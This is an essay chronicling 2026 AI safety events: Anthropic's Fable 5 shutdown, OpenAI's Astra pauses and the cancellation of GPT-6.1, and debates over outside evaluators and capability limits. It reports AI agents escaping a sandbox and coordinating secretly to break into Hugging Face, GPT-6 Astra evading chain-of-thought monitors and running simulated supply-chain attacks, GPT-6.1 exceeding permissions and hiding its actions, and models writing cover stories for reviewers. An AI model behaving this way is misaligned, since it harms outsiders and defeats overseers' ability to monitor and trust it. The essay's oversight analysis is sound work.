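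Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This gives some support to Sacks, who had said the problem should be easy to resolve. But officials may have wanted more than a technical fix. Willison quotes an Axios source who thought the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". On 19 June, with both models still offline, President Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

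### What the shutdown cost

Customers had Fable 5 for less than four days before losing it for about 19. They could still use Opus 4.8, so few would have had to stop work entirely. Gizmodo later cited billing data from 70,000 businesses in which Fable 5 made up 11% of spending on Anthropic. At Anthropic's June sales rate of about $47 billion a year, that share would be roughly $270 million over 19 days. Anthropic probably lost less, because many customers would have spent some of that money on its other models. Willison (2026) thought the low share reflected Fable 5's high price, so the figure is poor evidence that the shutdown drove customers away.

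Investors had to consider that the government might impose another ban. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, kept its central forecast of Anthropic's value near $1.1 trillion. Its pessimistic forecast was about $627 billion during the ban and recovered towards $720 billion afterwards.

Rivals gained less than they might have. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Kahn (2026) reported. OpenAI held the model back before launch, so unlike Anthropic it had no users to cut off. It released GPT-5.6 widely in July, and its annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter to date, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison summarises. It is unclear how much of that rise came from customers who had lost Fable 5.

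The repair also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would wrongly flag more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another article in The Batch, reported that within days of the model's return, users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before. Anthropic promised to reduce these false flags over the following weeks.

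Foreign users learned that Washington could cut them off within hours. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes French politicians, including the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Lutnick's order made no exception for allies, although the administration had a programme to sell them American AI. In April, foreign organisations needed Anthropic's permission to use its strongest model. When Fable 5 returned in July, those in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 and now needed the American government's agreement as well.

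## OpenAI's Astra models, August to November 2026: a delay, a partial launch and a cancellation

On 7 August 2026, five weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, OpenAI slowed work on its next large model, Astra, because the model might be able to attack other people's computers. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, at first only to selected organisations. On 28 September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. Unlike Anthropic in June, OpenAI was under no public order to take these steps, but it made all three decisions soon after its models had broken into another company's systems.

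### The incidents of the summer

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, and compromised parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models were working as *agents*, able to run programs and use other tools to complete a task. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI answered that it had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

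Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic's models got into outside systems during tests in which the company had mistakenly given them internet access, and Meta also reported an incident. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models took what AISI's *Incident Report* describes as sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in that case, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

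### August: OpenAI "cannot rule out" a critical ability

Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI slowed it under the Preparedness Framework, its set of capability thresholds. A model is "critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened (specially protected) systems and build working attacks on them. It is also critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

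On 7 August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra met either condition, but it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test Astra. OpenAI gave the news first to Axios. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its progress on a model because of hacking risks. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for the same reason in April, but had continued to use it internally.

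Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. After the break-in, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold and did not restart until 28 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

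These were real sacrifices, though OpenAI would have had to make some of them anyway to stop its models from breaking into another company. Outsiders also can't tell how long the pause delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

Most of the recorded reaction was favourable. Helen Toner, whose criticism of OpenAI had angered Sam Altman in 2023, called the pause a good sign and a possible guide for other developers. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several prominent staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had spoken for the company about GPT-3 in 2020. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, thought a temporary pause by one company was far too little. He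 wanted governments to intervene.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged their usual roles. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Altman had called Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos marketing in April, and he was now open to the same accusation. A model too good at hacking sounds impressive, and OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. But its announcement also reminded readers that it had lost control of earlier models, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

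### The September launch

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise led by experts, Astra built a file that took control of the computer when opened in a hardened browser.

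The outside evidence was a little weaker. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that attackers could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both of OpenAI's conditions concern hardened targets, so OpenAI could have argued for a lower grade on Irregular's results alone. It chose the more restrictive grade, which is some evidence that it was not simply looking for a reason to launch.

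Despite the grade, the framework allowed OpenAI to sell the model once the company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI made that judgement itself while rewriting the framework. Its main figure was that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get past its training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts shows why OpenAI also needed the classifiers and account monitoring it had to catch what the model let through.

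On 3 September OpenAI gave the model first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted security work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". Many subscribers had expected it at once. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that within hours Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" and wrote that he knew the wait was frustrating. The subscribers complained that a product they paid for was late. Unlike researchers in the case of GPT-2, they do not seem to have disputed the danger.

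Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing by welcoming reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. His remark became the headline, and anyone who suspected OpenAI of using danger to sell its model could cite it.

Developers monitor agents partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote there than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen this mainly when it asked for such behaviour, but took the trend seriously. If a model's written reasoning becomes less revealing, its developer has to rely more on the model's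 own reports of what it has done, and dishonesty in those reports was later one of the problems with GPT-6.1.

### Two sets of tests that disagreed

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. But in AISI's tests before the launch, the model carried out simulated *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other programs depend on. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which AISI published on 28 September, describes the tests. AISI gave the model an ordinary cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations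 (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). Another AI system simulated the whole setting, so nobody was harmed.

| Test of conduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | None observed |
| OpenAI: serious warnings in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
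| AISI: supply-chain attacks in simulated exercises | Lower rate | 29.2% |

Different test situations are a likelier reason for the disagreement than safeguards, because AISI had turned off the classifiers that block hacking and OpenAI had kept its safeguards from intervening in the first test. OpenAI built that test after the Hugging Face break-in, using the hardest tasks from the exercise its agents had been working on during the break-in. A model can learn to behave in situations like one that embarrassed its developer and still misbehave in others.

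OpenAI had conceded part of this before AISI published. On 9 September it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" across settings. Testing can miss failures even within one setting. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row.

AISI's result also has a weakness, because GPT-6 Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, where an attack hurts nobody. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on such tests, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was unsure of this and also attacked targets it had described as real. I agree that this is worrying, but the 29.2% cannot be used to predict how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

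### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

By 27 September, before AISI's report came out, OpenAI had again stopped training its latest models as reports of rogue agents increased, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). The next day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the newspaper. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported its actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission and tried to hide what it had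 or had not done. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without supervision, which is when these faults matter most.

The faults also make each other worse. In a hypothetical example, an agent oversteps its instructions in 20 of 1,000 tasks and admits it in 18, leaving two unreported. If a new version oversteps in 40 tasks and admits only half, 20 go unreported, which is ten times as many even though overstepping has only doubled.

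OpenAI had a public threshold for hacking, but none for this decision. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, and the accounts of her interview give no scores or passing mark. The decision does fit a promise from 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o and said it would let bad behaviour block future launches. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI would keep building on the same base model while it worked on the faults, so the decision was less final than "cancelled" suggests.

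### Who should make such decisions?

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the cancellation but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He pointed to the company's record: its agents had got into Australian government medical data, and it had apparently not told officials for weeks. He also argued that any company loses money by holding back its best model while rivals sell theirs, so one good decision doesn't mean the next will be good. He wanted governments to assess models and decide which were safe enough to release.

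A reader objected under the article that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. This is a fair point about withholding, but it doesn't address Jackson's concern, which is that somebody else should be able to stop a release the company favours. A regulator could have that power, and the company could still cancel its own product.

The British academics whose comments the Science Media Centre collected mostly agreed with Jackson. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step but wanted enforceable rules. He was tired of hearing companies discuss slowing down, because the more they discuss it, "the less change we see". Fazl Barez feared that companies might capture the regulation for their own benefit, even with outside evaluators involved. Andrea Baronchelli raised a technical difficulty for any regulator. His research shows that groups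 of agents can behave in ways that tests of individual agents do not predict, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a group.

### The hype charge in September

Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had cancelled the model to excite investors and the public. That accusation fits GPT-6.1 less well than the August delay. Customers might pay more for a model that is dangerously good at finding flaws, but they are unlikely to pay more for one that exceeds its instructions and hides it. Jackson also noted that investors had recently been reacting badly to talk of danger, as OpenAI must have known.

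Financial commentators had made a more general version of this accusation two weeks earlier, after Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI and Altman agreed with him. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, wrote that large companies were using such warnings to hold back smaller competitors. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management wanted evidence instead of fear. President Trump called predictions that AI would take over the world a hoax. Burry's theory could explain why a large company would campaign for regulation that small firms cannot afford, but a company that cancels its own product makes it easier for smaller competitors to sell theirs.

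### What the decisions cost

Jackson reported that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to move to Anthropic's models. He gave no numbers, and users who threaten to leave often don't. OpenAI also lost a possible highlight for DevDay, its conference for software developers, held in San Francisco the day after the news. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers missed an improvement they had been expecting without losing anything they already used.

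The sums may still be large. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September. If GPT-6.1 would have raised them by a tenth, which is only a guess, each month without it cost OpenAI roughly $420 million in lost sales.

The falls in chip shares that autumn are a poor measure of the cost because most had other causes. The largest came on 14 September, two weeks before the cancellation.

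| Date | What happened to chip shares | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Nvidia fell 3.3% and the main American chip index nearly 6% | AI leaders' calls to slow down, and OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 |
| 28 September | Chip shares fell in Asia, and the Seoul market was very weak | Worry about the safety of AI models, in Jackson's account |
| 30 September to 6 October | Nvidia rose for five trading days in a row | None given |
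| 8 October | Nvidia fell 2.9% | OpenAI's sales, about $20 billion a year below expectations |

Fan (2026), in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元* ("Rivers of blood") for Yicai, put the worldwide loss on 14 September at more than $500 billion. Investors expected slower development to reduce demand for chips. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) gives the same main cause. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy the chips, rose that day because they might profit from spending less. The fall therefore reflected investors' views on who would gain from a slowdown more than their view of AI as a business. The 11% fall in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, is closer to a judgement on OpenAI itself.

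*MÄRKTE ASIEN/Uneinheitlich* (Gosenheimer, 2026), a Dow Jones market report, recorded the weakness in Asia at the start of trading on 28 September. Jackson's account implies that OpenAI announced the cancellation after investors had reacted, so they were probably responding to the training pause reported that weekend. Chip shares fell again in October because OpenAI's revenue was disappointing, as Zheng (2026) explained for Yicai in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期* ("OpenAI's annualised revenue reportedly misses expectations"). The revenue figures ran only to the end of September, so the absence of a model due in October cannot have lowered them. The August delay might have, but nobody has published figures that would show it.

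### Sincere, or forced?

The summer's incidents showed that agents do go beyond their instructions and hide it, and that this harms outsiders. They make OpenAI's warning easier to believe, and nobody could call the danger of GPT-6.1 imaginary, as people did with GPT-2. They also make OpenAI's motive harder to judge.

But the incidents also made a release riskier for OpenAI. In the earlier worked example, withholding a model could leave an insincere developer 20 worse off, so it preferred to release. Suppose that another break-in would now bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and that releasing a model with known faults therefore carries an expected loss of 30. The developer would then withhold the model to avoid the larger loss, even if it didn't care about anyone else's safety. Outsiders can therefore infer less about OpenAI's intentions from the cancellation than they could have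 from the same decision a year earlier.

Jackson describes the decision as apparently unilateral, so the pressure came from OpenAI's own circumstances. OpenAI could probably have launched the model with extra monitoring and a warning, as it had launched GPT-6 Astra despite its reduced monitorability. Its decision not to do so counts somewhat in its favour, but its apparent silence about the Australian data counts against it, because outsiders get too favourable a picture of a company that announces its restraint promptly and its accidents late.

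### GPT-6.2 Astra

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the cancelled version. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into a company network called Zero Energy with their hacking safeguards turned off. The institute built the network, had its security design reviewed, and deliberately left no way in. The result shows how much damage GPT-6.2 could do if it went beyond its instructions. The test did not measure how often it does so or whether it would admit it, so it does not establish whether OpenAI had fixed the two faults.

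To answer that, an outside evaluator would have to test all three versions, using the two tests GPT-6.1 failed and new ones that OpenAI had never seen. The new tests would be needed because, as Barez warned in September, training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place.

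## Outside checks and shared limits proposed in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. She had more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them.

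The sources worried that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. The cheating was becoming harder to catch because the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people checking it.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since the models responsible were unreleased. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm while the company trains, tests or uses it internally.

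Yicai reported that some of the public heard such warnings as boasting. If they were boasts, they had some basis, because an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The proof shows how capable the model is at mathematics, but not whether Anthropic can control it. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, a concern the company would be unlikely to advertise. But these employees spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree with them.

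### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside each company

Dario Amodei had proposed a way to check such matters in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He also thought that a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

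Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and he believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan began with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. The rest depended on others. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements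 with authoritarian ones.

Embedded evaluators could answer questions that outsiders can only guess about. If one had worked at Anthropic in 2022, the public might now know whether the company had enough chips to launch Claude when it decided to wait.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Embedded evaluators only partly address this concern, because a company that invites them in can also decide what they may publish.

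### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the American evaluator, had already begun something close to a trial of the idea. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing power, test scores and the use of AI in research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

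METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. It was very uncertain about both, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The same calculation for all developers' models together gave 1.4 times.

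Readers could not examine most of the reasons for this conclusion. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company that wants the industry to slow down could reasonably worry about that, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would have removed the same passages.

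The terms gave METR some protection. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement, but METR was not selling the models and had shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a weak staff survey.

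The access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but it made the speedup sound well below two.

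In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated R&D. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests the review may have had some influence, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without it.

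A company could still abuse such an arrangement by redacting whatever embarrasses it and calling it commercially sensitive. Nathan Calvin, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suspected that the redacted material included a measure of how well Anthropic's models predict text, though he had no inside knowledge. If he was right, Anthropic withheld figures in November that it was willing to publish a month later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but he wanted Congress to subpoena the full version so that legislators could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

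### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

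The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly right, because an employee can be right to speak to an evaluator and still send it something the company has a legitimate reason to protect. Outsiders can't decide who was right without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules applied, and neither side's public statements settle that. Even if OpenAI was right, the dispute could make evaluation harder, because employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may say less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing with evaluators in writing on what staff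 may show them, and by letting someone outside the company settle disputes.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a check based on a number instead of interviews. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity scores of its successive models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and suggested using this measure for shared safety standards. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

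*Perplexity*, the score that researchers had argued over with GPT-2, is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text:

*perplexity* = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the *loss*. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logs are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that, the perplexity, is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every token twice the probability would have a perplexity of 2.

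Developers measure perplexity after *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, so they can tell early whether a model is approaching a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that the measure has remained useful while many standard tests have become obsolete. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. By the reasoning about costly signals, this makes the publication better evidence of sincerity than the proposal, which did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

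Altman and Brockman left out most of what would make a limit enforceable. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on their post, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That was true of the proposal as it stood, though Altman and Brockman presented it as the start of a discussion.

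Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures and published the equivalent record for Anthropic's models, but objected that a limit on pretraining loss would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a speed limit for AI, Anthropic responds"), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

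*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) anticipated this weakness. It warned that new laws assumed companies would make AI more capable mainly by scaling up pretraining, just as they were turning to other methods. Mowshowitz found little difference in OpenAI's perplexity scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so perplexity is more informative now than when Caputo wrote, but it still leaves out reinforcement learning.

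Kaplan also thought companies could easily cheat. A developer might change its training so that the model's loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Scores are hard to compare even when nobody cheats, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 40. A model that divides the passage into 20 tokens has an average of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while one that uses 25 tokens has an average of 1.6 and a perplexity of about 5. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but it would not catch a developer who made the score worse on purpose. An embedded evaluator might catch this by testing the model on texts the developer had never seen and looking for unexplained changes in training.

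Kaplan also objected that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that do not behave as intended. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated settings for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers an estimate of how much a limit could still achieve. It compares open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity. Over time, their scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for every developer, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a fixed limit. Ivanov thinks a limit could halve the speed of progress at most, because companies would put more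 effort into their other methods.

Kaplan wanted developers to track loss alongside a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last three are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure. If the companies had agreed never to exceed twice their earlier rate of progress, METR could not have said with confidence, even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, whether the company had exceeded that limit.

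### The case for compulsory testing

As long as these arrangements are voluntary, companies can withdraw from them, just as they can rewrite their own capability thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei therefore outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of progress. He had earlier argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful models should have to pass technical tests, as aeroplanes do, and that their release should be blocked or reversed if they failed. Altman had also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September.

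A law requiring all companies to pass the same tests would protect a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. Outsiders would also have less need to judge a company's motives, because a large enough penalty for releasing a model that failed the tests would deter insincere developers too.

Tests before release would not be enough, though, if a model can do harm while it is still internal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before they would have faced such a test. A law would also have to cover training and internal use, which means giving inspectors access to the companies' most closely guarded work. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access, but a government might struggle to hire enough people who could understand the work.

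Opponents fear that officials would make arbitrary decisions. They can cite an export-control order, issued in June without a stated reason, that took Claude Fable 5 off the market. Legislators could require regulators to publish their criteria, give reasons and allow appeals. But developers can train a model to pass any test they know about, so regulators would have to keep some tests secret. A company that failed a secret test would find it harder to challenge the result.

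Large companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. Even without improper influence, compulsory tests favour them because a small company would have to pay as much per test as a large one. If testing a model cost $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would spend 0.04% of that revenue, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Some readers of Amodei's earlier essay saw it as an attempt to outlaw competitors, especially those that publish open weights. A government could pay for the tests or exempt weak models, but a small developer with a dangerous model would still have to meet the same standard, or the law would not cover the danger it was meant to address.

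An agreement between rivals to slow down may also be suspected of limiting competition. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more for less. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A government asked to approve such an agreement would have to consider who gains from it, which depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 150 on some measure of ability and its rival's scores 140. Limiting both to five points of improvement a year would keep the leader ten points ahead, while capping both at 155 would let the rival catch up.

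In September, when Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, Amodei wrote about limits on the rate of progress. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on the level of ability. If Karpf was right about who was ahead, each proposal would suit the company that made it. Both companies may be sincere, but their possible self-interest is a good reason to let someone else choose the limit.
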